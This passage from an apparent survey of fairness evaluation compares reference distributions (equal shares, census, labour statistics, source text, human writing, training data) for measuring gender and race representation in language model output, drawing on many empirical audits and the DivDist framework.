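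The argument for matching readers instead is that they are the people a text affects. If a publisher in London commissions stories set in Nigeria for British schools, the children who may feel left out, or learn whom to expect in a story, live in Britain. Matching the resident population would still mean using Nigeria's figures. Zheng and colleagues can answer that they excluded writing for a particular audience from the start. But every text has readers, so that exception could cover much of what people use general-purpose models for, and the developers of these models rarely know who the readers will be.

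The language of the prompt raises a similar problem. In a preliminary test of one model, Zheng and colleagues found that 68% of characters were women when the prompts were in English and 43% when the same prompts were in Chinese. Someone who thinks the relevant public is the language's speakers could set a different target for each version. Zheng and colleagues hold that writing a prompt in English does not settle whom the story represents, which seems right for a story set in a named country. But when a prompt names no place, their argument gives no way to identify the residents, and the language may be the only clue to the setting.

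Their general reply is that the choice of public depends on the model's declared use, so people who disagree about the public should argue about the use. They admit that several publics may count at once and that they have no general rule for combining them. They also admit that they can't stop a developer from declaring whichever use makes its model look best, although publishing the declaration lets others object to it.

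Two studies that both compare a model's output with the residents of the same country can still use different reference figures. Zheng and colleagues put American Indians and Alaska Natives at 0.68% of the US population, while Shieh and colleagues put them at 1.3%. Much of the gap arises because Zheng and colleagues' table counts anyone who is also Hispanic in the Hispanic group instead. A model that matched the lower figure would have a representation ratio of about 0.5 against the higher one, and would appear to underrepresent the group by about half.

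### Groups too small to appear

Even if a model's characters match the census perfectly, a reader may never meet some groups. Pacific Islanders are 0.19% of the population, so they would supply about 1,900 characters in a million American stories. Someone who read 100 of those stories would have an 83% chance of meeting none. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, who are 0.68% of the population, the chance would be about 50%.

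Zheng and colleagues reply that measuring a model is separate from correcting it. They offer the census shares as a baseline for diagnosis and do not object to raising a small group's share for a good reason. Anyone who does so should state the purpose, the groups that benefit, the size of the increase and the groups whose shares fall as a result. This separation is reasonable as long as developers use the census shares only for diagnosis. A developer who trained a model to minimise its distance from the census would be using those shares as a target, and would push a small group back down to its population share whenever the model mentioned it more often.

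Shieh and colleagues can reply that the models they tested were far from the point where this would matter. They searched all 500,000 stories for words that name particular groups and found 109 stories containing *Native American*, 13 containing *Inuit* and none containing *Pacific Islander*, *Native Hawaiian* or *Samoa*. Stories of 100 words seldom mention anyone's race, so these counts are not comparable with census shares, but they do show how rarely the text identified a character as belonging to one of these groups. In 68 of the 109 stories, *Native American* appeared only as a historical topic that students were studying.

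People still disagree about whether to judge representation across all stories or in the stories each reader sees. Equal weight per resident makes sense across all stories, where 1,900 characters in a million are a fair share for a group that makes up 0.19% of the population. But if a child should sometimes meet a character from her own group, the standard has to apply to the few dozen stories she reads, and matching the census would usually give a small group no characters in those.

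## The case for matching who holds the role

A population reference is the same for every job, so a model that matched it would make about half of its American construction workers women. Women actually hold about 4% of construction and extraction jobs, according to labour statistics cited in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026). People who think output about a job should reflect those who do it therefore prefer an occupational reference, in which rᵢ is group *i*'s share of the people who now hold the role.

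An occupational reference fits HELM's stereotypical association measure, which is already calculated separately for each profession. About 20% of American software developers are women. If 20% of the gendered words in a model's texts about software developers are female, the score is 0.30 against equal shares and 0 against the occupational reference. If half of the words are female, the score is 0 against equal shares and 0.30 against the occupational reference.

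### Not misinforming the reader

The case for an occupational reference starts with accuracy, because readers pick up ideas about who does which job from what they read, and a widely used model could mislead many of them. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) raise this worry in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, after finding that ten models wrote far more women into stories about work than US labour statistics would predict. They accept that such stories might weaken old stereotypes, but warn that readers could come to believe that women are the majority in jobs held mostly by men.

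Output that overstates a group's share of a role can also hide inequality. If half the chief executives in a model's stories are women, a reader may conclude that women no longer have trouble reaching the top job. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions "diversity washing", which signals inclusivity without reflecting real proportions.

Some users need realistic proportions for practical reasons. Designers and product developers use models to write personas, which are short profiles of imaginary customers or workers. If a firm used 1,000 invented construction workers, half of them women, to decide how many safety harnesses of each size to stock, it would order the wrong quantities. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about medical diagnosis, where accurate statistics matter for safety.

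The argument is simpler for factual questions than for stories. The question "What share of construction workers are women?" has a correct answer, and a model that answers "half" is wrong. When a model invents characters, only the pattern across many stories can be wrong, and the argument depends on readers taking that pattern as information about the workforce.

Making each answer as accurate as possible can make the overall pattern less accurate. Suppose a model has to guess the sex of an unknown software developer, and 80% of developers are men. It will be right most often, 80% of the time, if it always guesses a man, but then 1,000 guesses will include no women. To match the workforce, as an occupational reference requires, it has to guess a woman 20% of the time. If it does so at random, only 68% of its guesses will be right.

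### Early audits of GPT-3 and GPT-2

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and briefly tested how it associated gender with jobs. They gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probability of a male continuation, such as *man*, with that of a female one. The male continuation was more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations they tried, including banker, legislator, mason and sheriff. The female continuation was more likely for midwife, nurse and receptionist.

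For each occupation, they also took the logarithm of the female probability divided by the male one. The average was −1.11 for the plain opening, −1.15 when the worker was "incompetent" and −2.14 when the worker was "competent". If these are natural logarithms, male words were typically about three times as likely as female words in the first two cases and more than eight times as likely in the third.

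An occupation counted as leaning male if GPT-3 was more likely to produce male words than female ones, so the dividing line was an even split. Brown and colleagues didn't compare the results with job statistics, so the finding that 83% of occupations leaned male can't show whether GPT-3 exaggerated, matched or understated the real imbalance. The effect of adding *competent* to the prompt is harder to defend as accuracy, because the jobs stayed the same.

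Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, compared a model's output with the US workforce. They chose the smallest version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, because it was the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Their prompts specified a gender and left the model to fill in the job, as in "The woman works as a". Some prompts also specified an ethnicity, a religion or another attribute. They took the 50 most common jobs from 396,000 completions and matched 44 to categories in US labour statistics for 2019.

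Because the researchers chose how many prompts mentioned women, they couldn't read women's share of a job directly from the counts. They used eight combinations of gender and ethnicity equally often, so each made up 12.5% of the prompts. They then multiplied each combination's results by its real share of workers divided by 12.5%, so a group with 5% of workers got a weight of 0.4. The overall balance between groups in their results therefore comes from the real shares of workers, and only the differences between jobs come from GPT-2.

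For most jobs, the adjusted shares were close to the real ones. GPT-2 overstated women's share by an average of 8.7 percentage points in occupations where they held less than a quarter of the jobs, and understated it by 6.5 points where they held more than three quarters. It therefore understated how unevenly men and women are spread across jobs. Kirk and colleagues suggest that exceptional cases, such as male nurses, may be overrepresented in the training text.

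The same completions look more stereotyped when sorted by gender. The five most common jobs for women made up 41% of the completions about women, while the top five in the labour statistics employ 17% of working women. For men the figures were 24% and 10%. GPT-2 could get the share of maids who are women roughly right and still mention maids far too often. Comparing its output with an occupational reference would not reveal this, because the comparison covers only who holds each job, not how often the model mentions it.

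Kirk and colleagues conclude that models should not make occupational segregation look worse than it is. They leave open whether a model should reflect the existing skew or correct it.

### Training a model towards real or even shares

Jiang and colleagues leave that choice to the user. They set two targets for each of 25 British and 14 American occupations. The "real" target is the gender split in labour statistics, and the "even" target is half men and half women. They then tested how close four small open models came to each target, and whether training could bring them closer.

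For each occupation they gave the model 100 rewordings of a question such as "What is the gender of the nurse?" and calculated the mean absolute error, the average gap between a group's observed share and its target share:

mean absolute error = ( |p₁ − r₁| + |p₂ − r₂| + … + |pₖ − rₖ| ) / k

This error equals the total variation distance when there are two groups, but only two fifths of that distance when there are five racial groups, so errors for gender and race are not comparable. The results for gender in the American occupations were as follows.

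| Model | As released: real | As released: even | After training: real | After training: even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.130 | 0.306 | 0.086 | 0.061 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.159 | 0.300 | 0.158 | 0.054 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.131 | 0.356 | 0.108 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.305 | 0.269 | 0.068 | 0.075 |

Three of the four models started out closer to the real shares than to even ones, but they tended to exaggerate the skew. Women are 21% of software developers in the American statistics but only 8% in the answers of an untuned model.

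The training method adds a marker for each gender to the model's vocabulary. One part of the training adjusts the markers' probabilities to match the target, and another teaches the model to write text that fits the marker it has drawn. The method works for either target, so its success is not a reason to prefer one over the other. Stating the target percentages in the prompt instead often increased the error. For the larger Qwen model, the error against real American shares rose from 0.130 to 0.231.

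Stories were much harder to control. When Jiang and colleagues asked the larger Qwen model for a day in the life of an American worker, training did not change its error, which stayed at 0.26 against real shares and 0.38 against even ones.

### Other models and other prompts

Other audits also find that models follow the gender skew of the workforce. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) examines the pronouns that 22 models chose for 40 occupations held mostly by women and 40 held mostly by men. Almost all the models overused *she* for the occupations held mostly by women and used mainly *he* for the others.

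Larger commercial models sometimes reverse the real gender majority in a job. Van der Linden and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations and collected more than 1.5 million. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. In 27 of the 164 pairings of a model with an occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, so the models were not always choosing the likeliest gender. Of these reversals, 20 put women in the majority in a mostly male job. All four models made most chefs women, although women are 23% of American chefs.

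*LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) found the same mixture in four models of that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The models made almost all nurses women and almost all construction workers men, but they made far more lawyers, chief executives and software engineers women than the statistics would predict. The audits differ widely on software jobs.

| Audit | Model | What the prompt asked for | Men among software developers or engineers |
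|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics | – | – | about 80% |
| Kirk and colleagues | GPT-2 | a job for a man or a woman | over 90% |
| Jiang and colleagues | an untuned small model | the gender of a developer | 92% |
| *LLM Bias Evaluation* | Gemini 1.5 Pro | a story | 1% |
| van der Linden and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | a worker's profile | 15% |

The models differ in size and maker, but size can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues tested models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters, which also wrote more women into story openings than the labour statistics would suggest. The form of the request also seems to matter. The larger Qwen model that Jiang and colleagues tested was twice as far from real American shares in stories as in answers to direct questions.

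In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) tested how the type of request affects the gender that models assign to a role. They surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1. The models' answers largely agreed with the survey. When the researchers instead asked for film scenes, podcasts and other media about someone in the role, the share of men rose. The models' direct answers about who cooks corresponded to about 16% men, but 79% of the cooks in the generated media were men.

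The shift was large in Hindi and Yoruba and clear in Swahili, but small when the researchers asked in English about India, Kenya or Nigeria. Kazemi and colleagues think their results differ from those of Chen and colleagues because their own prompts name a nationality and use several languages, and because the two teams identify a character's gender differently. Chen and colleagues infer it from the character's name.

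### Job shares as an outcome

Zheng and colleagues object to using even perfectly accurate job statistics as a standard. Who holds a job today depends on schooling and training, barriers to entry and promotion, personnel practices, and discrimination. Kirk and colleagues add career breaks, the need for flexible hours, and beliefs about which skills suit women. A group's share of a job combines all these causes without showing how much each contributed, so an evaluator can't use it to decide which differences a story should preserve.

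Zheng and colleagues also point out that a character can do a job convincingly without belonging to the group that usually does it. In their tests, women made up at least 77% of the American chief executives that each model invented, far above the real share. By this argument, the gap is an error only if the output was meant to reflect the present workforce.

The accuracy argument relies on stories influencing readers, but that influence can also count against it. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which people who don't see themselves in a profession are less likely to think they could enter it, while role models who defy the stereotype increase motivation. If stories have this effect, a model that matches today's workforce helps preserve its current makeup. The accuracy argument concerns what readers believe about the workforce, but a story about a woman engineer could make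 those beliefs less accurate and still make readers more hopeful about what is open to them.

van der Linden and colleagues therefore use labour statistics only as a baseline for describing output. They compare a model's shares with the real ones across all 41 jobs, which lets them separate two kinds of distortion. A model may raise or lower a group's share in most jobs, or it may make jobs that are already lopsided more so. An even split would not reveal the difference, because it ignores how lopsided each job really is.

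### Fidelity as a declared aim

A supporter of the occupational reference can reply that users sometimes want output that matches the actual workforce. Zheng and colleagues accept this aim for workforce simulation and historical reconstruction if the evaluator declares and defends it. A researcher who simulates how a hospital's nurses would respond to a new shift pattern needs simulated nurses who resemble the ones the hospital employs. The researcher can reproduce that workforce without approving of how it came about.

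Historical writing needs a reference distribution based on who held the role at the time. For a novel set in a law firm in 1950, today's labour statistics and equal shares would both be the wrong reference.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers, which van der Linden and colleagues cite as an example of harmful over-representation. A request for soldiers of Nazi Germany refers to a real army at a particular time, so the right reference distribution was the makeup of that army, and a general preference for diversity was no reason to depart from it.

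Even a study that states its aim of matching who holds the role may lack suitable figures. Kazemi and colleagues found no comparable job statistics for Kenya or Nigeria. For India, their survey agreed closely with official figures on formal jobs such as doctor and engineer (a correlation of 0.89) but much less over all 12 occupations (0.42). They attribute the gap to informal work, where official surveys undercount women. A model that matched the official figures would repeat the undercount.

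Race raises a different problem in the American statistics, because the categories overlap. Van der Linden and colleagues report that, compared with real shares, the four models underrepresented white workers by an average of 31 percentage points and black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. These differences add up to −11, but they would add up to zero if both sets of shares totalled 100%. The statistics can count one person as both white and Hispanic, while the models almost always gave a worker a single label. Some of the apparent shortage of white workers may therefore come from this difference in labelling.

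Kazemi and colleagues told models to match the actual demographics of people who perform the role in the named country, but this did not reliably improve the results. Asking for balance lowered the correlation between GPT-5.1's output and the survey from 0.45 to −0.22. The researchers also say that a model that matches local patterns will reproduce some that the society may be trying to change, while one trained towards balance imposes its developers' values.

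### Keeping some causes and removing others

An evaluator who finds some causes of a disparity acceptable and others unfair may want shares that are neither today's nor equal. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) offer a way to choose between the causes. In their main example, an analyst needs invented job applicants to test an employment service. The analyst supplies each applicant's sex and age, and a language model fills in education, employment and salary.

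They split the difference between men and women in an outcome such as salary into three parts. The direct part is what sex contributes other than through education or employment. The indirect part runs through those attributes, for instance when men and women have different schooling and schooling affects pay. The spurious part comes from background characteristics, such as a difference in age between the men and women in the data. In their notation:

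total gap = direct effect − indirect effect − spurious effect

The indirect and spurious effects have minus signs because they are measured in the opposite direction from the direct effect. Suppose men earn $10,000 more than women on average, with direct, indirect and spurious effects of $5,000, −$3,000 and −$2,000. If their contributions to the gap simply add up, removing the direct effect leaves a gap of $5,000. The analyst could justify keeping the indirect effect by arguing that education is relevant to pay, an exception known in discrimination law as business necessity.

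To apply these choices, the software estimates how attributes are really related, using survey data and a causal diagram of which attributes affect which others. It adjusts the data to remove the effects the user has rejected. It then draws a complete set of attributes for each person and instructs the language model to write a story containing them. The language model therefore doesn't have to produce the right proportions itself, which the models tested by Jiang and colleagues and by Kazemi and colleagues failed to do.

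Okanović and colleagues tried this with four models on three American surveys and one artificial population. With none of the three effects removed, the disparities in the stories were close to the real ones. Removing all three left a gap that was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons.

The method also works in reverse, when the user gives someone's age, education and employment and asks for the person's sex. Okanović and colleagues prove that the answer depends only on background characteristics such as age, provided the causal diagram is right and every effect of sex on the other attributes has been removed. If occupation were one of those other attributes, women's share of every job would then equal their share of people with the same background, which is a population reference adjusted for background. Removing none of the effects would give the occupational reference,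 and removing only some would give a different target for each job.

The user still has to decide which causes are acceptable, which is hard for education. Keeping the effects that run through education preserves any discrimination at school, but removing them also removes differences that arose because men and women freely chose different subjects. Okanović and colleagues say that these judgements require expert knowledge and attention to the groups affected. Their method also needs representative population data and a credible causal diagram, and a user who has only a table of job shares has neither.

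## The case for comparing with other text

Equal shares, population shares and job shares all come from outside the text that a model works with. Another view is that researchers should compare a model's output with other text, so that the score measures only the skew the model adds. If a model's sources mention men more often than women, the output's distance from equal shares combines the sources' skew with any skew the model adds. Using the shares in the sources as the reference removes the sources' skew from the score.

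Researchers have used three kinds of text as baselines for model output. Comparing output with the input, such as an article to be summarised, tests whether the model is faithful to that document. Comparing it with human writing on the same subject tests whether the model differs from human writers. Comparing it with the training data tests whether the model has strengthened a pattern it learned.

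### The input as the reference

Suppose an article mentions eight men and two women, once each, and a summary keeps the same proportions, so the observed shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The summary scores ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3 against the equal-mention reference and 0 against the input. It could score 0 against equal shares by mentioning both women and only two of the men, but that would leave out three quarters of the men and none of the women.

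In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) object to HELM's use of equal shares as the reference for news summaries. A model can meet that standard only by counteracting any skew in the articles, which makes its summaries less faithful. Steen and Markert ask instead that two people who matter equally to an article have the same chance of appearing in its summary, whatever their gender. They keep HELM's word lists and formula but use the shares in the articles as the reference.

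The change matters because most of the gendered words in the articles are male. Steen and Markert found that male words made up 62% of the gendered words in CNN/DailyMail articles and 74% in XSum articles, the two collections that HELM uses. A summariser that kept those shares would score 0.12 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.24 on XSum when compared with equal shares.

To test both references, they wrote four simple programs that summarise an article by copying sentences from it. One takes three random sentences and another takes the first three. The "topic" program takes six sentences from each sports article, one from each family article and three from any other article. The "sexist" program picks the sentences with the most male words from sports articles and those with the most female words from family articles.

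| Program | Equal shares, CNN/DailyMail | Equal shares, XSum | Input shares, CNN/DailyMail | Input shares, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| First three | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Topic | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Sexist | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The sexist program looks the least biased when compared with equal shares, because the female words it adds in family articles offset the male skew elsewhere. With the input as the reference, the two programs that ignore content correctly show no bias. But the topic program still ranks as more biased than the sexist one, although it never looks at gender and only takes more from sports articles, where 14% of the gendered words are female. Changing the reference therefore doesn't fully isolate what a summariser does with gender, because gender and subject are correlated in the news.

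Steen and Markert controlled the input. They took 683 news articles in which annotators had already marked which names and pronouns refer to the same person, and changed first names, pronouns and titles to make 20 versions of each article, with half the people male and half female. Gender no longer depended on an article's topic, and the input was roughly balanced, so it largely stopped mattering whether the output was compared with equal shares or with the input's shares.

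Steen and Markert tested seven old summarisers: two versions each of BART and Pegasus, and three sizes of Llama 2. The summarisers' word-count scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.07. A separate measure, which counted people instead of words, also showed almost no difference in whom the models selected. To check that the test could detect bias, they told one Llama model to focus on women, and its word-count score rose from 0.07 to 0.42.

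Among the people whom the models invented, however, between 81% and 94% of those whose gender the researchers could identify were men. Many were politicians from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon, and sometimes a model restored a name that the researchers had replaced. BART and Pegasus also credited summaries to CNN or BBC contributors, most of them men, who had nothing to do with the article. Invented people have no counterpart in the input, so even researchers who favour the input as a reference need another one for content that a model makes up. Steen and Markert compared these shares with an even split.

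One version of BART also wrote "first woman" or "first female" 23 times about women appointed to powerful positions, but "first man" only once. The phrases present such appointments as abnormal, and a word count does not detect this framing.

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight newer models on the same gender-swapped articles. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer, GPT-4.1 scored 0.30, Claude 4 scored 0.43, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.64 and a small Llama model scored 0.75. The score combines how models select real people with how they invent new ones, so it can't show whether newer models still select men and women evenly.

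Models do add a skew in at least one other selection task. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) gave models a pool of articles and had them choose which to cite. Claude Sonnet and Haiku favoured whichever gender had written most of the pool, while GPT-4o favoured male authors even when they were the minority. The input pool is the natural reference here, since a model could cite mostly men simply because men wrote most of the articles it was given.

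### Human writing as the reference

When a model writes freely, there is no source document, but researchers can compare its text with what people wrote from the same starting point. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) did this with 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". GPT-2, BERT and CTRL completed the openings, and the original sentences served as the human baseline. Users can steer CTRL towards the style of Wikipedia or of two Reddit forums.

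For openings about professions, Dhamala and colleagues labelled each text male, female or neutral according to its most strongly gendered word. They calculated the ratio of male to female texts in each of four fields, such as healthcare and science, and averaged the ratios. Adding up their counts across the fields before comparing the genders gives a somewhat different result.

| Source | Average male-to-female ratio | Male share of all gendered texts |
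|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.29 | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 3.18 | 69% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 2.94 | 66% |
| CTRL, "thoughts" forum | 2.15 | 64% |
| CTRL, "opinions" forum | 1.85 | 59% |
| BERT | 1.25 | 48% |

Only two of the five model settings were more male than Wikipedia by the average ratio, but three were by the pooled share. The average ratio depends heavily on science and technology, where Wikipedia had 66 male texts and 10 female ones.

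How biased BERT appears depends on the reference. Its pooled share is only 0.02 from an even split, which is nearly perfect by HELM's standard, but 0.11 from Wikipedia's share. That is slightly further from Wikipedia than GPT-2, at 0.10, although BERT's texts are less male than Wikipedia's and GPT-2's are more male.

Dhamala and colleagues warn against treating Wikipedia as a fair baseline, since its authors are demographically unrepresentative and its text has biases similar to those of the models. Fewer than 18% of its biographies are about women, according to research cited by Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*

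Comparisons with other human texts give different results. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, found that five of six models magnified the gender bias of human-written news. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) examines masculine generics, which are masculine words used for people in general. All the models in that study had a higher overall rate of bias than one collection of human responses but a similar rate to another. Whether the models had made the bias worse therefore depended on which human responses the researchers used for comparison.

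*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), the study of talking-animal stories described earlier, has the closest match between human and model tasks. It compared the models with 1,327 people who had completed almost the same story opening, in which an animal says it must go to the river.

| Main character | People | Six models, river stories |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 13.4% | 2.8% |
| Masculine | 39.8% | 31.6% |
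| Neutral or no pronoun | 46.7% | 65.6% |

People made the animal female about five times as often as the models did. The models also wrote fewer male characters than people did, but that difference was much smaller. Without the human baseline, a reader might suppose that the models were only reproducing the habits of human storytellers.

The sample is not representative of people in general, let alone of authors. The respondents were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, who answered through social media or email. They also saw an introduction, meant to disguise the survey's purpose, that the models did not see. Neither problem is likely to explain a fivefold difference, but both make the human shares poorly suited as a precise target.

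### Training data and bias amplification

Bias amplification means that a skew is larger in a model's output than in its training text. If 70% of the gendered words near *engineer* are male in the training text and 80% are male in the output, the model has amplified the skew by 10 percentage points. But in the small networks that Bordia and Bowman tested in 2019, associations were weaker in the output than in the training text.

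Measuring amplification requires access to the training data, which the developers of most commercial models don't publish. Thaler and colleagues used OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its training collection, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the job. They then generated more than three million texts about the same jobs and calculated:

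average change = the sum over all jobs of (women's share in the output − women's share in the training data) / number of jobs

A negative result means that women appear less often in the model's output than in its training data. This amplifies the skew in jobs where the data already lean male but reduces it in jobs where the data lean female, so the result has to be interpreted alongside the original shares.

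In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 jobs were associated more often with women than with men. The output of the base model, which was trained only on Dolma, was skewed further in the same direction. Women's share fell by about 7 percentage points in construction jobs and 16 points in farming, fishing and forestry. The average distance from equal shares rose from 0.25 in the data to 0.35 in the output.

Some of that increase may come from how Thaler and colleagues counted. They discarded every output text that contained both male and female words. Suppose 30% of gendered words are female and each text contains two, chosen independently. Then 9% of texts have only female words and 49% have only male ones, so women's share of the remaining texts is about 16%. The filter alone would make a model that matched its training data appear to amplify the skew. Words in real texts are not independent, since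 a story about one woman repeats *she*, so the filter's effect is probably smaller.

Further training reversed the direction. Developers had trained one version, OLMo 7B Instruct, on example answers and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In architecture and engineering, women's share was about 51 points higher in its output than in Dolma. The average distance from equal shares was 0.25 in both Dolma and the model's output, although Dolma leaned male and the output leaned female in most fields. A researcher who used only the equal-mention reference would have seen no change.

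A newer model shows the same shift. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the workers' gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions to tasks. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise a 50% share of women to about 76%, or a 10% share to about 26%.

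Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the roughly 2.1 million example answers. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, making up about 52% of the gendered words, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly associated with men. Neither finding explains the shift. Word counts in training text are therefore a weak guide to what training does to a model, particularly in later stages. For instance, a model trained on pairs of answers learns from how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones. In the pairs used for the older Instruct model, Thaler and colleagues found an average gender imbalance of 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Although both sets leaned male, the difference between them could have pushed the model towards writing about women.

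### When the source is skewed

The main objection to any text baseline is that it inherits the skew of its source. A summariser that scores 0 against XSum articles has matched their gender balance, which may itself be unfair, and would still give its readers about three male words for every female one. If being left out of the news harms women, it harms them whether an editor or a model leaves them out.

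Supporters can reply that the comparison is meant to separate those two questions. If a summariser drops women whom the articles mention, its developer should fix it. If the articles rarely mention women, the newspaper's editors are the ones who can change that. A summariser that balanced the genders would hide the problem from anyone who relied on its summaries. Steen and Markert state that their definitions assume a user who wants a faithful summary, whatever biases the document contains.

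This reply is convincing when output is compared with the input, because a summary is supposed to represent its source. That gives a reason to treat the input shares as a target and not only as a point of comparison. A storyteller has no similar duty to match Wikipedia or the readers of a website. The reply is weakest for training data, because developers choose that data and are responsible for the choice. A model that matched Dolma perfectly would still associate most jobs with men.

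Treating human writing as a target can penalise an improvement. Among the animals with a gender in the river stories, 25% were female in the human versions and 8% in the models' versions, a distance of 0.17. A model that made half of them female would be 0.25 from the human baseline, so it would score worse than the models that made only 8% female. Finkley and colleagues avoid this mistake. They use the human stories to show how far the models depart from human habits, but call for a more equal distribution of genders than either people or models produced.

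## The case for having no default reference

Equal shares, population shares, job shares and text baselines each suit some uses of a mention count but not others. A bias metric could instead have no default reference. On this view, bias is always relative to something, so the metric should take the reference as an input, and evaluators should state and justify their choice.

Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, give the example of a translation system that exactly reproduces the patterns in its training data. The system is unbiased relative to that data, but it may be biased relative to a standard for society, because the data itself may be biased by that standard. They argue that most measures hide this dependence on the reference by treating bias as absolute.

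Stating the reference also helps researchers see what they disagree about. Two researchers may accept the same counts but report different scores because one compares the counts with equal shares and the other with labour statistics. If both state their references, they can see that they disagree only about what the model ought to write.

### DivDist, a measure with an open reference

Bommasani and Liang define social bias as the divergence of observed associations, between a concept and a set of social groups, from reference associations. The concept might be *scientist* and the groups women and men. Their framework, DivDist (short for "divergence between distributions"), turns this definition into a number in three steps:

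1. Measure how strongly the concept is associated with each group, which gives one number per group, s₁ to sₖ, none of them negative.
2. Divide each number by the total to get shares, p₁ to pₖ, as HELM does with its counts.
3. Add up the absolute differences from the reference shares: bias = |p₁ − r₁| + … + |pₖ − rₖ|.

The result is twice the total variation distance that HELM uses. If 60 of 100 passages about nurses associate the nurse with women and 40 with men, the bias is 0.2 relative to equal shares, 0.6 relative to a workforce that is 90% women, and 0 relative to training text with the same 60:40 split.

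Many older measures subtract one group's association from the other's. Bommasani and Liang prove that several of these are special cases of DivDist. With two groups and equal reference shares, the third step reduces to a rescaled version of the same difference, (s₁ − s₂) / (s₁ + s₂), where s₁ is the larger number. Researchers who used those measures therefore chose a reference of one half for each group, whether or not they said so.

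Bommasani and Liang name three kinds of reference: an ideal, such as equal association with every group; the social status quo, such as American labour statistics; and a technical contrast, such as the model's training data. Only an ideal is necessarily a target, and the other two can be used just for comparison. Bommasani and Liang blur this difference by describing every reference as the associations that hold when there is no bias.

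They built five measures that differ only in the first step. Two are for text. In one, people read passages and judge which group the concept is associated with. In the other, a program counts a three-sentence passage for a group only if it contains a word from that group's word list and none from any other group's list. A third measure compares word embeddings. The last two use the internal representations that a language model computes for a word in context. One averages them into a single embedding, and the other trains a small classifier to predict the group from them.

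### What the validation tests support

Bommasani and Liang tested the measures against eight criteria from the social sciences, six for validity and two for reliability.

| Criterion | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Measured gender bias for eight strongly gendered professions | Matched American stereotypes, except for *librarian* in tests using Wikipedia |
| Content validity | Compared DivDist with the definition of bias | Each step corresponds to a part of the definition |
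| Convergent validity | Compared the human and automatic text measures on the same professions | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Predictive validity | Compared bias in word embeddings with American employment data | Rank correlations of 0.83 (gender) and 0.84 (race) across the decades of the 20th century, and 0.42 and 0.37 across professions in 2010 |
| Hypothesis validity | Used the measures to study GPT-2 and eight attempts to remove bias from embeddings | GPT-2's output was slightly less biased than its training data, and only one attempt lowered the score |
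| Consequential validity | Considered how others use the measures | HELM had adopted them |
| Annotator agreement | Had five researchers label 40 passages | Agreement of 0.79, where 1 is perfect |
| Sensitivity | Changed the word lists, the second step and the distance formula | Rank correlations of 0.79 to 1.00 with the original scores |

The two text measures are highly correlated but differ greatly in level. For *nurse* in Wikipedia, the human judgements correspond to a female share of about 87% and the automatic count to about 60%, possibly because a male word near *nurse* often refers to a patient or a doctor. Both methods rank nursing as a female profession, so the correlation is high, but bias measured as distance from a reference depends on the share itself. Compared with a workforce that is 90% women, the human judgements show almost no bias and the automatic count shows a great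 deal.

The employment results concern word embeddings, so they are weak evidence about counting words in text. Even for embeddings, three older measures correlated more strongly with the 2010 gender figures than DivDist did, the best of them at 0.63. HELM's count also differs from the one that Bommasani and Liang validated. HELM adds up every occurrence of every listed word, including those in texts that mention both genders. HELM's adoption of the measures is evidence that people use them, but consequential validity requires that their use has good effects.

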